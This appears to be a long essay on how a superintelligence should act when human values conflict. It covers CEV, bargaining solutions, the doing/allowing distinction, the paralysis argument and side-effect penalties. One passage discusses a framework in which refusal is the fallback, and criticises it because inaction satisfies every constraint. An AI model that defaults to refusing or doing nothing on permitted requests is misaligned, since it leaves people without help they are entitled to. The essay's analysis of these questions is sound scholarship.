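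The same reader suggests, as a partial reply, that peace might make the problem easier to solve because countries would be under less pressure to compete economically. A country that fears invasion can't risk falling behind its neighbours, so it may hand work to machines faster than its people would like. But a company that fears bankruptcy will do the same in peacetime. The reply works only to the extent that the pressure is military, because the watchman does nothing about the rest.

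The Nanny might make things worse. By ending scarcity, it would free people from having to work, but refusing to work is one way ordinary people have made governments and employers listen, and they would lose much of that power. Yudkowsky wanted first aid that stopped short of doing humanity's work for it, partly to keep people in charge of their own future.

The designers could add the loss of human influence to the list, but it is much harder to define than an invasion. Harmful propaganda is also hard to define. A superintelligence controlled by one country could use it to do great damage to another country's culture, and the watchman could prevent this only if it had a rule for telling manipulation from persuasion. The reader who raises both dangers also warns that a slightly wrong rule here might be more likely to cause lock-in than the watchman's other duties.

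### Bargaining when nobody can fight

Countries negotiate today knowing that war is possible if talks fail. A ban on war changes what each side gets without a deal, and so changes what each can demand.

Suppose a small country holds an island worth 100 to it and 100 to a stronger neighbour. The neighbour has a 70% chance of winning a war over it, and a war would cost each side 20. By fighting, the neighbour can expect

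$$0.7 \times 100 - 20 = 50$$

so it will refuse any settlement worth less than 50. Once the watchman bans war, the neighbour can get nothing without the owner's consent, and the owner can keep the whole island.

Most people would prefer this to letting strong countries take what they like. But the outcome depends on who holds the island when the ban begins. The neighbour has a reason to seize it the week before, so announcing the watchman in advance could cause some of the wars it is supposed to prevent. A power that expects to gain by using its army may also refuse to sign. One of Neyman's readers doubts that any major nation would give up the option of invading as a last resort.

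Another reader suggests that on Earth the new no-deal outcome could be present property rights without war. This rule is workable, and many countries could probably accept it. It is also a clear case of what Sunstein calls status quo neutrality, because it treats today's borders and fortunes, including those that earlier wars produced, as the natural starting point.

Nobody owns space yet, so there are no current owners for the watchman to protect. It can stop countries from claiming space for now, but if their talks never succeed, nobody gets any of it. People who want space left alone would therefore have little reason to compromise. If the watchman instead divided space equally between countries when talks failed, small countries would have a reason to block a deal, and if it divided space by population, India and China would. The reader who raised the problem adds that major powers may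 reject any version that leaves them worse off than they would be without a watchman. The builders might then have to decide who gets what before they could switch it on, even though its main attraction was letting people postpone such questions until they were wiser.

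## The case for acting on partial agreement or a bargain

Yudkowsky came to think that designers should hardly ever accept a finding of "no agreement", as a team does when it stops or hands the world to a night watchman. On Arbital's page about CEV, he calls it "suspicious and unexpected" if a procedure finds that people share no wish, not even to stay alive. He thinks designers who get this result have probably chosen a silly definition of what a person wants and should rethink it.

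Other writers accept that the disagreement is real and look for something else an AI could act on, such as fixed standards of conduct or a bargain between people who want different things.

### When to blame the definition

Some invented numbers show how the faulty-definition reply works. Suppose the designers think there is a 30% chance that their definition is faulty, and that a faulty definition finds no agreement half the time. If a sound definition would do so only 1% of the time, the chance that a finding of no agreement comes from a faulty definition is

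$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.5}{0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times 0.01} \approx 96\%$$

Someone who sees an even chance that human wishes are irreconcilable would replace the 1% with 50%, and the chance that the definition is to blame would fall to 30%. The strength of the reply therefore depends on how confident we are that people share some wishes.

Yudkowsky supports that belief by asking what it means to help people. If two people ask for juice and you can bring only one kind, you should bring something safe that they both like. If there isn't one, he suggests a kind that one person likes and the other doesn't much mind, with a coin toss or something similar to decide who wins, because that is as helpful as anyone could be in the circumstances.

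A single person's wishes can conflict too. Arbital describes someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these choices, but you could still help him. You could let him choose from all three at once, serve whichever he would enjoy most, or leave the choice to him and just check that the pizza isn't poisoned. You could work out what he would ask for if he knew his preferences were circular. Arbital lists refusing to have anything to do with him as one of the unhelpful responses.

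This is a good argument against treating inconsistency as a reason to do nothing. It gives less guidance on what to do instead, because these methods can lead to different pizzas and a designer has to pick a method. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) finds it relatively clear what assisting one person means, but doubts that its account extends readily to many people with different values. A coin toss is a fair way to choose a juice because the loser only gets a dull drink, but if a coin decided whether anyone could escape ageing, half of humanity might lose what it cares about most.

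### Values that may not fit together

In a review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Olle Haggstrom asked whether human values might be fundamentally incoherent, so that any attempt to untangle them would fail. As a possible example, he described a future in which people lie in bed forever, wired to machines that stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Nearly everyone would reject this future, and Haggstrom thinks this is because those people have nothing to strive for.

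We want a future with something to strive for, so something must be missing from it. But a future that supplied the missing thing would be better, since otherwise the thing wouldn't be worth striving for. If we keep supplying what is missing, we may end up back in the beds with the machines. Then even a superintelligence could offer no future we would accept. Haggstrom says he doesn't know how serious this problem is.

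The argument assumes that if something is worth striving for, a world that already contains it must be better. But a climber can want to reach a summit without wanting a helicopter to put her there. Even if the puzzle has no solution, it concerns only the best possible future, and people who can't say what the best life is can still agree that starving at the age of two is bad.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that it is useful to look for a hidden common goal. In their view, societies work despite deep disagreements that no argument would remove, because norms, courts and legislatures keep conflicts under control. They criticise CEV for suggesting that moral disagreements all come from misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject.

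They also argue that preventing AI from killing everyone is a controversial goal. People who all prefer to live still disagree about whether to spend money on preventing this or on something else, such as caring for the sick.

Part of this criticism doesn't apply to CEV. Arbital says that all humans are unlikely to share the same underlying moral questions, and a CEV system is supposed to leave unshared wishes alone. The point about money is a stronger objection, because a superintelligence that acts on a shared wish still has to decide how much of everything else to give up for it.

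Leibo and colleagues would rather ask how people can live together while they disagree. They expect every decision about a shared AI system to produce winners and losers, and they want to keep the losers engaged in society. This aim is sensible, but institutions also need fallbacks. When a legislature is deadlocked, for example, the old law usually stays in force.

### A fixed floor

Arbital's staged vote was meant to guard against agreement on something bad, a danger *Position* also discusses. Citing UNICEF, it reports that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 suffer violent "discipline" in a given month, and that roughly 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. An AI that faithfully reflected people's values would reflect these attitudes too.

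The paper therefore proposes minimum standards that no preference can override. The AI's objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, within the constraints of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. For example, it may draft a persuasive sales pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. Beyond these standards, the AI adapts to local language and custom. On real trade-offs, such as growth against conservation, it presents the range of reasonable views.

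One objection is that these four standards come from a particular culture. According to the paper, any defence of them does come from some tradition, but each standard has a benchmark outside people's preferences. A statement's accuracy can be checked against the facts, for instance, and a plan's competence against its outcomes. Outsiders can therefore check whether an AI meets the standards. But these benchmarks don't show that honesty should always outrank kindness, and the paper's standards rule out a comforting lie even when it would help.

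The floor also excludes less than its supporters might hope. Physical punishment at home is legal in over 130 jurisdictions by the paper's count, so requiring lawfulness doesn't rule it out there.

The floor has a larger gap as a fallback for a superintelligence, because a system with no agreed goal could meet all of it by doing nothing. Competence needs a goal, which the paper leaves to the user. If the user is humanity and humanity has no agreed goal, the floor limits how the system may act without giving it anything to do. Refusing a request satisfies every constraint, and the paper makes refusal the fallback when no other response does.

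### Deals without a shared wish

People can bargain without the widely shared wish that coherence requires, as long as their different wishes can be satisfied together. Suppose one camp wants to mine the Moon and another wants to leave it alone. They share no wish about the Moon, but they might split it in half. If the miners care only about the metal and their opponents only about the view from Earth, mining only the far side gives both camps everything they want.

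*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) proves a general version of this. When two parties learn to distinguish different aspects of what they are dividing, and care about those aspects to different degrees, both can expect a better bargain. In the best case, where they care about entirely different aspects, each party's payoff rises from ½ to 1. Extrapolation includes learning more, so a CEV system might discover many such deals even if it found few shared wishes.

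Bargaining theory also needs to know what happens if the parties reach no deal. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a two-party bargain as a set of possible agreements plus a "disagreement point", which gives each party's payoff if talks fail. The standard method, the Nash bargaining solution, picks the agreement that maximises

$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2)$$

Here *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>2</sub> are the parties' payoffs from the deal, and *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are their payoffs without one. It is the only method that meets four conditions:

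- It never passes up a change that would help one party without hurting the other.
- It treats parties in identical positions identically.
- It gives the same answer whatever scale each party's payoffs are on.
- Its choice stays the same if someone removes options it didn't choose.

If a superintelligence proposes bargains and does nothing when they fail, the prospect of inaction influences the terms of every bargain, including those that succeed.

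### How the present sets the price

Let Rosa and Emil divide 10 units of some new benefit, with each unit worth 1 to whoever gets it. If the present is worth 0 to both, the Nash solution gives them 5 each. Now suppose Emil is suffering, so the present is worth −4 to him, and a deal would end his suffering. If Rosa gets *x* units, the method maximises

$$(x-0)\big((10-x)-(-4)\big) = x(14-x)$$

The maximum is at *x* = 7, so Rosa gets 7 and Emil gets 3. Each gains 7 compared with the present, and under this method Emil's gain includes the end of his suffering.

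| Worth of the present to Rosa | Worth of the present to Emil | Rosa's share | Emil's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | −4 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | −4 | 9 | 1 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, state the general rule that whoever gains little from a deal has the stronger bargaining position. Rosa has that position here because she can tolerate a failure to agree, while Emil can't. If his suffering and his share of the benefit both mattered ten times as much to him, the split would still be 7–3, because the result doesn't depend on the scale of each party's payoffs.

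A rival method, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, divides gains in proportion to the most each party could have gained. If neither share can fall below zero, Rosa could gain at most 10 and Emil at most 14, and the split is about 5.8 to 4.2. Emil gets more under this method, but his share is still smaller than Rosa's because he started out worse off.

*Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) doesn't treat the choice of no-deal outcome as a significant assumption, partly because one can stipulate the payoffs. In this example, stipulating −4 instead of 0 leaves Emil with three units instead of five.

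The effect shrinks if there is much more to share. With 1,000 units, the split is 502 to 498, and Emil has little reason to object. A superintelligence might create such abundance. But a reader commenting on Arbital's page points out that abundance settles conflicts only to the extent that people want happy, normal lives of their own. Many also care about what happens in the rest of the world.

Whether to treat ageing is a dispute of that kind. Suppose one camp wants nobody treated, another wants everyone treated, and each values its favourite outcome at 1 and the other camp's at 0. Both value offering treatment only to those who ask at 0.7. If both camps get 0 without a deal, the Nash bargaining solution is this compromise. But if the superintelligence does nothing when there is no deal, the first camp gets 1 without one. Any compromise would leave that camp worse off, so it has no reason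 to agree, and nobody is treated.

### Trading one dispute for another

Putting two disputes into one bargain can help. Suppose half of humanity wants treatment for ageing above all and mildly prefers that animal farming continue. The other half wants farming to end above all and mildly prefers that nobody escape ageing. The payoffs below adapt an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, with those of the half that wants treatment first:

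| | Farming ends | Farming continues |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment for ageing | 9, 9 | 10, −10 |
| No treatment for ageing | −10, 10 | −9, −9 |

A system that checked each question separately would find humanity evenly split on both. If it then did nothing, it would leave each half at −9. If it considered the two questions together, it would find a deal worth 9 to each half. This is the strongest case for bargaining rather than doing nothing, because both halves would be much better off with a deal even though they agree on neither question.

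The bargain works because each half dislikes the present for a different reason. If one half were content with the present on both questions, inaction would give it 10, and it would refuse a deal worth 9.

The result of a bargain also depends on which disputes it covers. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the Nash method, because nobody can consider every decision at once. A superintelligence could consider far more decisions together than people can, but someone would still have to decide which ones to include.

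### Starting from somewhere else

Designers who dislike what inaction does to Emil could choose a different no-deal outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, writing about a person torn between moral theories, suggest two besides "doing nothing". One gives each party the worst payoff it could get from any available option. The other is a lottery in which one party, chosen at random, gets its way entirely.

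Their example of a charity choosing between grants shows a problem with using the worst payoff. One moral view counts the welfare of all species, and the other counts only humans. Cash transfers to poor people are worth 10 on both views. Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans but also harms some animals is worth 15 on the all-species view and 9 on the humans-only view. A campaign for veganism is worth 20 on the all-species view and 0 on the humans-only view. The worst payoffs are therefore 10 for the all-species view and 0 for the humans-only view, and if the two views have equal weight, the Nash solution picks the eradication.

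A fourth applicant proposes injecting rats with randomly selected chemicals, which is worth −50 on the all-species view and 0 on the other. This is not the best option on either view, but it lowers the all-species view's worst payoff to −50. The product for cash transfers is then 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for the eradication, so the charity switches to cash transfers. The all-species view now has less influence on the choice because an option that is very bad on that view was added to the list.

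*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops Bostrom's idea of an imaginary parliament in which delegates represent moral theories. The delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, although the option with the most votes actually wins. This looks fairer than a plain vote because even a small group can threaten a small chance of an outcome that others hate, which gives the majority a reason to compromise.

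In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. Forty of the parliament's hundred delegates favour pork pie, and the rest have varying objections to pork and clams. Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably choose lentil curry, which few delegates would put first but nobody strongly opposes.

Arbital's page on CEV suggests a parliament of this kind for people's extrapolated wishes. Thomas Cederborg found a flaw in this use of it, which Yudkowsky acknowledged in a note added in 2023. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven worth +1 to each of them, and the other 1% sincerely want to create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. If a lottery decides what happens without a deal, each of the 99% expects

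$$0.99 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-100) = -0.01$$

A future in which the 1% take every resource but leave the others unharmed is worth 0 to the majority, which is better than the −0.01 they expect from the lottery. The majority would therefore concede almost everything to avoid the lottery. A group can demand more when it wants to do more harm. If the hell were worth −10,000, the majority's expected payoff would be about −99, and they would accept a milder hell to avoid the worse one.

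People understandably missed this flaw, because one person's moral theories seldom call for torture. Some people, however, do want others to suffer. The coin toss over juice is a small lottery of the same kind, and it is safe only because neither drinker wants the other poisoned. Yudkowsky calls the flaw more than sufficient reason not to start from the lottery. He adds that anyone who can't reliably spot it, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

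A plain majority vote would remove the minority's threat, but 51% of people could then do whatever they liked to the other 49%.

### Why inaction is safer, and whom it favours

If the superintelligence does nothing when no deal is reached, the 99% can refuse any deal that makes them worse off than they are now. The hateful 1% can threaten only what they could do without the superintelligence. If the present is worth 0 to everyone and the bargain is over 10 units of ordinary benefit, a Nash bargaining solution that weights groups by size gives the 1% about 0.1 units. Adding horrific options doesn't change this, because inaction stays the same whatever else the superintelligence could do.

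Inaction still favours people who are content with the present, as the example of Rosa and Emil shows. It also favours people who aren't afraid of rival developers. Suppose Emil isn't suffering but thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival's launch will leave him 10 units worse off, while Rosa isn't worried. His no-deal payoff is again −4, so he again gets 3 units and she gets 7.

Cederborg has pointed out that anything a superintelligence does will make at least one person worse off, even if it is only someone who hates to see others do well. So if each of billions of people has a veto, no deal is possible and the system does nothing. To avoid this, designers would have to decide whose objections the system can override.

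Cederborg suggests ignoring a wish about another person unless it expresses concern for that person's wellbeing or that person approves of counting it. Under this rule, nobody could demand a hell for others or block a cure out of spite. But the rule would not be neutral on ageing, because the wish that other people grow old and die would count only if its holders sincerely believed that a longer life would be bad for those people.

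## Whether leaving a harm alone differs from causing it

A superintelligence that finds no agreement in human wishes and does nothing will let people die whom it could have saved. If letting someone die is much easier to justify than killing them, its designers can defend this without relying on what anybody would want on reflection. If the two are equally bad, a do-nothing fallback needs as strong a justification as one that kills.

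Most people see a difference between causing a harm and leaving it alone. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of how philosophers draw the line, describes a rescuer who is driving two badly injured men to hospital and sees a third man, Charlie, trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. Freeing Charlie would take so long that the two passengers would die, and it seems permissible to drive on. If the boulder is instead blocking the road, and the rescuer can reach the hospital in time only by pushing it down the slope onto Charlie, pushing it seems wrong, even though one man dies and two live in both cases.

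These reactions reflect the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Someone can accept the doctrine and still think allowing harm is often wrong.

### Where the line falls

Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how a person is related to the sequence of events that ends in harm. You do harm if you start the sequence, or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. You allow harm if you fail to stop the sequence, or remove something that would have stopped it. Foot thought doing harm was harder to justify because people's rights against interference are generally stronger than their rights to help. Most of us think it is worse to murder someone for the price of a winter coat than to buy the coat with money we had meant for Oxfam.

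Warren Quinn asked whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act. The rescuer who drives past Charlie is acting, but the driving explains Charlie's death only because it explains why nobody freed him. Quinn defended the doctrine by appealing to people's authority over their own bodies. If others were allowed to injure or kill you whenever they would gain more than you would lose, your body would in effect belong to the community.

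Woollard argues in *The New Trolley Problem* that ownership also requires some freedom to allow harm. A laptop isn't really yours if anyone may take it, or if you must type strangers' work on it whenever that would help them more than it burdens you. On her account, you do harm when an unbroken chain of events leads from your behaviour to the victim, as when the rescuer pushes the boulder and it rolls into Charlie. You allow harm when the only link is the absence of something of yours, such as a car you could have parked in the boulder's way.

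If a superintelligence has never intervened and lets a famine run its course, it allows the deaths on all three accounts. How far this excuses its designers depends on what helping would involve. Woollard thinks people must make substantial sacrifices to prevent harm when they are personally involved in an emergency, so even a firm believer in the doctrine can condemn someone who lets a child die to save a little effort. The doctrine is a much better reason for restraint when the system can help only by harming someone else. Flying a vaccine to willing parents harms nobody, but destroying a rival's data centre harms the night staff inside, and preventing a somewhat larger number of deaths may not justify it.

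### The case against the distinction

James Rachels compared two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones goes to the bathroom meaning to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith. He concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die, so when a killing is worse, something else about the case must explain why. In *Killing and Starving to Death*, he applied this to famine. Each of us could save some people by giving to relief, and he held that letting them die is just as bad as killing them.

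Quinn replied that how hard an act is to justify is a separate matter from how bad it is when nothing justifies it. The police can enter your home on grounds that would not be good enough for a neighbour, but a police break-in without good grounds is no better than a neighbour's, and may be worse. Smith and Jones have no justification at all, so they may be equally wicked even if killing someone usually takes far more to justify than letting them die. This answers Rachels's argument, though it doesn't show that the doctrine is true.

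Shelly Kagan also rejects the distinction but thinks Rachels generalized too quickly from one pair of cases. Kagan instead attacks the definitions. One natural definition is that you allow a harm if it would have happened even if you had never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives his counterexample. A king's younger son squanders his inheritance and begs his elder brother, the new king, for food. The brother refuses, and the younger man starves. Without an elder brother, he would have inherited the throne and lived, so the definition wrongly counts the refusal as a killing.

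The definition also excludes some harms that a person does cause. Frances Howard-Snyder imagines Franz, an SS officer who tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home, his colleague Hans would have done it in the same way at the same time, but Franz still killed the prisoner.

These examples apply directly to the causal sense of "neutral", in which events go as they would have without the AI, because that is very nearly the definition that Kagan and Howard-Snyder refute. Suppose a team launches a careless superintelligence that kills millions, and a rival's system would otherwise have killed the same people the same week. The team has made no difference to who dies, but like Franz, it has still done harm.

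Inaction can also be causally neutral without being innocent. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett pointed out that we learn nothing about your conduct from something bad that happened in your absence, but we do if you were there, could have prevented it and chose not to. He thought only confusion could make choosing not to act look like being absent. Designers who say that a machine's inaction merely leaves the world as it was are relying on that confusion, unless they can also give a reason for leaving it that way.

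Some doubts about the distinction are harder to answer. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid*, considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. If you let the two die, the world loses one more whole life, with everything good in it. He finds it hard to believe that how you act on a single occasion could matter more than that life.

Frances Kamm offers an example that supports the distinction between killing and letting die. A runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander could divert it onto another track, where it would kill five others. If killing were no worse than letting die, it shouldn't matter what the bystander does. But almost nobody thinks the bystander may divert the trolley, and it's hard to see why that would be wrong unless doing harm needs a justification that allowing it doesn't.

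### Switching off help that people rely on

The distinction is less clear when a system has already begun to help. In an example from McMahan, someone jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a free-standing net underneath. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, the enemy kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves it to catch two other people about to fall elsewhere, McMahan thinks the firefighter only lets the first jumper die, though the physical act is the same.

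McMahan, in *The Morality of Assisting Others to Die*, treats life support the same way. If a physician connects a patient to a machine and later removes it at the patient's request, the physician stops saving the patient and so lets the patient die. A third party who removed the machine would generally be killing the patient.

McMahan's test has two parts. Removing protection counts as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it. In addition, the protection must either need continued support from that person or not have started working yet. Applied to a superintelligence that has been helping people while it searches for agreement, the test gives different answers for different kinds of help:

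| What happens | Who provided the protection | Does it need continued support? | Result on McMahan's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builders stop the system from running ventilators they supplied | The builders | Yes | Allowing harm |
| The builders have the system take down a finished flood wall that it built | The builders | No | Doing harm |
| The system disconnects ventilators that the hospital already owned | The hospital | Yes | Doing harm |
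| A foreign government shuts the system down | The builders | Yes | Doing harm |

The first row seems to favour builders who want to stop. If they supplied the help and it takes continued work, they may withdraw it, and they allow the deaths that follow rather than cause them. But suppose the system ran a city's hospitals so well for two years that the city let half its nurses go. Some patients who die after the shutdown would have lived if the builders had never offered help, because a nurse would have looked after them.

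Kamm thinks letting die is easier to justify partly because the victim loses only the life he would have had through the agent's help. These patients lose more, because the builders in effect replaced the patients' existing care with better care and then took the better care away. Stopping therefore looks much more like doing harm than the first row suggests. So the claim that stopping leaves humanity no worse off holds only while nobody depends on the system. Builders who had let people become dependent could still stop it, but they would first owe the city time to hire and train new nurses.

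Even when withdrawing help counts as allowing harm, it may be very wrong. According to *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, many people would call it murder if someone pulled his own net from under a falling man just to save its expensive frame from the heat. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland put cases like this in a third category, enabling harm. They think people should sacrifice more to avoid enabling a harm than to avoid allowing one, but less than to avoid doing one. If they are right, shutting down a superintelligence that people rely on needs more justification than never launching it, even if the same number of people die either way.

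### The paralysis argument

A strict ban on doing harm can seem to support a do-nothing fallback, but its supporters should worry that it would also require people to do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) argue in *The Paralysis Argument* that this follows if doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it.

The argument starts with a drive to the supermarket, which slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child is born. Nothing that child or the child's descendants do would have happened without the trip.

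Some of those people will kill someone in a road accident. According to figures MacAskill and Mogensen cite, an American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three in every thousand are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred is involved in a fatal crash. If the drive eventually changes the identities of thousands of motorists, it indirectly causes dozens of fatal crashes. It also prevents about as many, since the people who would otherwise have been born would have crashed too.

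The deaths caused and the deaths prevented don't cancel out. To show why, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a sealed box containing a pair of magic dice. If you shake the box, you get a dollar. If the total is below average, someone's life is also saved. Otherwise, someone is killed. Anyone who thinks killing is harder to justify than failing to save will say you mustn't shake the box, because a chance of saving a life doesn't make up for an equal chance of taking one.

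Some invented numbers show how this adds up. Suppose a death you cause counts *k* times as heavily as a death you prevent, and an act unforeseeably causes *N* deaths and prevents *N* others. Its indirect effects then score

$$N - kN = -(k-1)N$$

If *k* is 3 and *N* is 1,000, the score is −2,000, so the act would have to save more than 2,000 people in foreseeable ways to make up for it. Deaths you merely allow don't carry the extra weight, so if you stay at home, the unforeseeable harms and benefits balance. The larger an act's effects on the future, the worse it looks compared with staying at home. A superintelligence that delivered vaccines to every country would change far more conceptions than a shopper would, so this ban would count against it far more heavily.

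MacAskill and Mogensen say that if ordinary principles about harm lead to paralysis, as in the Jain ideal of sitting motionless until one starves, the principles need revising. A designer who used the argument to defend a do-nothing fallback would be accepting a conclusion that MacAskill and Mogensen regard as absurd.

MacAskill and Mogensen consider several ways to escape this conclusion. One is to ignore effects that nobody could foresee. But if "unforeseeable" means "below some fixed probability", this would permit you to press a button whose chance of killing a million people was just under that threshold. Another is that the later drivers are responsible for their own crashes. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that an arms dealer who supplies a murderous dictator is still involved in the killings, even though other people fire the weapons and another dealer would have made the sale.

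A more promising answer is that the drive doesn't raise anyone's risk in advance, since for any particular person, the trip is as likely to prevent a fatal accident as to cause one. In a 2023 reply, the philosopher Charlotte Unruh also makes the special objection to doing harm depend on how an act affects people's risks beforehand.

MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a town that is considering buying an ambulance whose on-board AI prevents it from braking for a pedestrian when running that person over would save two or more patients inside. Each resident has the same chance as any other of being the pedestrian or one of the patients, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would still be wrong for the town to use it. If they are right, the designers of a superintelligence can't justify every harm it does by showing that its rules reduced everyone's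 risk in advance.

Doing nothing may also do harm. If an earthquake throws you onto someone's chest and you lie there until she suffocates, you have killed her by keeping still. MacAskill and Mogensen aren't sure what makes this case different from ordinary inaction, so they aren't fully confident that their argument favours keeping still. They also point out that you would have to act to seal yourself off from the world. To hide in a bomb shelter in Utah, you would first have to buy it, stock it and drive there, changing the traffic on the way. A team that seals a superintelligence in a box has the same problem, because hiring the staff and building the data centre have already changed who will be born.

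MacAskill and Mogensen's preferred solution is to act for the sake of the very long-term future, for example by reducing the risk of human extinction. The expected benefits are then as large and lasting as the unforeseeable harms. But this permits only acts that serve that purpose, so it is extremely demanding. Someone who accepts their premises has to choose between doing almost nothing and devoting everything to the far future. Neither is the modest restraint people usually mean when they ask a superintelligence to leave things alone.

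### Writing the ban into a machine

Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argues that AI systems should be prohibited from acts such as killing, however great the benefit. If an AI is set to kill millions of people, its goals are far more likely to be wrong than the killing is to be justified, so a ban would block some of the worst results of wrong goals.

A ban on taking any risk of killing would forbid driving to the supermarket, even without the paralysis argument. Barrington therefore has the system estimate how badly an act is expected to break its duty, and then round the result. If the system rounds expected deaths to the nearest tenth, a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person rounds to zero, so the system may take that risk for a good enough reason. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people is 1,000 expected deaths, which doesn't round to zero. This works well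 for ordinary traffic accidents, but if the system must also count thousands of deaths far in the future, those won't round to zero either.

Combining a duty not to kill with no duty to save has a stranger consequence. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a hundred-chamber revolver at Amber, with only one chamber loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line with the barrel, pulling the trigger will kill her, but not pulling it will lead to many other deaths. If it isn't, pulling the trigger will only frighten her, and nobody else is in danger.

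If Ronnie knew that the gun would fire, his duty would forbid him to pull the trigger. If he knew that it wouldn't, he would have no reason to frighten Amber. But if he doesn't know, and his 1% risk of killing her rounds to zero, he should pull the trigger to protect the others. A system with Ronnie's duties would therefore save more people by not checking the gun. People value such a machine for how much it knows, but the more it learned about which of its acts would kill someone, the less it would be willing to do.

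### The designer's position

A designer who writes a fallback decides in advance what a machine will do, possibly for people who are not yet born, whereas someone beside a pond decides on the spot whether to jump in. Woollard has used driverless cars to examine how the distinction between causing a harm and leaving it alone applies to such designers.

The prohibition on doing harm still applies when a machine is acting. Suppose a driverless car is taking a dying passenger to hospital down a narrow road, and a pedestrian is trapped ahead. If the car stops, the passenger will die, and if it goes on, it will crush the pedestrian. Woollard thinks it must stop, as a human driver would have to, because the pedestrian's body belongs to the pedestrian no matter what is driving the car.

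The permission to allow harm is much weaker. In a case from Geoff Keeling, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. An empty driverless car could brake and let the crowd die, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him but saving the crowd. Keeling thinks it would be too demanding to require the car to intervene. Woollard sets aside whether killing the motorcyclist would be permissible, and asks whom the requirement would burden. The car has no life of its own to give up. Its programmers already have to write some instruction for this situation, and writing "intervene" demands no more of them than writing "brake".

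Much of the defence of a do-nothing fallback doesn't apply to a superintelligence. People may refuse to spend their whole lives helping strangers because their time and their bodies belong to them. But a superintelligence that delivers food doesn't use up its designers' lives, and the designers have to write a fallback in any case. If that fallback leaves a child to starve when the system could feed the child without harming anyone, the designers can't appeal to the freedom that lets an ordinary person spend an evening at home.

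Woollard allows that requiring intervention could be too demanding in some circumstances. Programmers might face blame or prosecution if people disagreed about whether the intervention was permissible. It might also be too hard to make the car intervene in the right cases without making it behave badly in others. Both problems are serious for a system that has found no agreement, and are good reasons for designers to limit what it does. But these reasons concern consent and reliability, and they apply much more strongly to destroying a data centre than to delivering a vaccine.

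Woollard also considers a car with people inside. If it drives into the path of a crash to protect others, it carries its passengers into danger without their choosing to sacrifice themselves. She suggests that a human driver's permission to allow harm becomes, for these passengers, a protection against having harm done to them. With a superintelligence, everyone is in the position of the passengers. Any intervention that could go badly wrong exposes people to danger whether or not they agreed to it, so a designer who wants the system to act has to justify imposing that risk on them.

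It is less clear when a designer counts as doing what her machine does. Quinn imagined a passenger on a train heading for someone tied to the tracks. The passenger could stop the train but lets it continue because he is on his way to rescue five other people. Quinn thought the passenger would be killing the person on the tracks, because he controls the train and wants it to go on. Woollard doubts that control and intention settle the matter. If you see a log rolling towards your enemy and gladly let it hit him, you control the outcome and want it, but you haven't done the harm. If your car skids into a pedestrian because you are too frightened to steer away, you have done the harm even though you didn't want to hit anyone. People treat a car as an extension of its driver, but they haven't yet settled how to treat machines that drive themselves. Woollard thinks existing ideas may leave the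 answer open, so society will partly have to negotiate it.

The designers' past conduct also matters. Suppose you put poison in a teapot this morning, and this afternoon you can either warn the person who is about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. You would normally save the five, but here it seems you must warn the drinker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nathan Hanna uses cases like this to argue that letting yourself become a killer is worse than merely letting someone die. Failing to warn still isn't as bad as killing, because you may not run over an innocent person to deliver the warning.

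A team whose own work has helped its rivals may be in a similar position. Even if it switches off its system and leaves the race, it has a stronger duty to help prevent a rival's careless launch than someone who never took part, though this duty doesn't allow it to do whatever prevention takes.

### What inaction is compared with

The baseline that researchers choose when they try to limit an AI system's side effects can change how the system behaves. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested three baselines on simple agents that learned by trial and error to move around small grids. At each step, an agent received

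$$r - \beta d$$

where *r* is the reward for its task, *d* measures how far the world has moved from the baseline, and *β* sets how much that matters.

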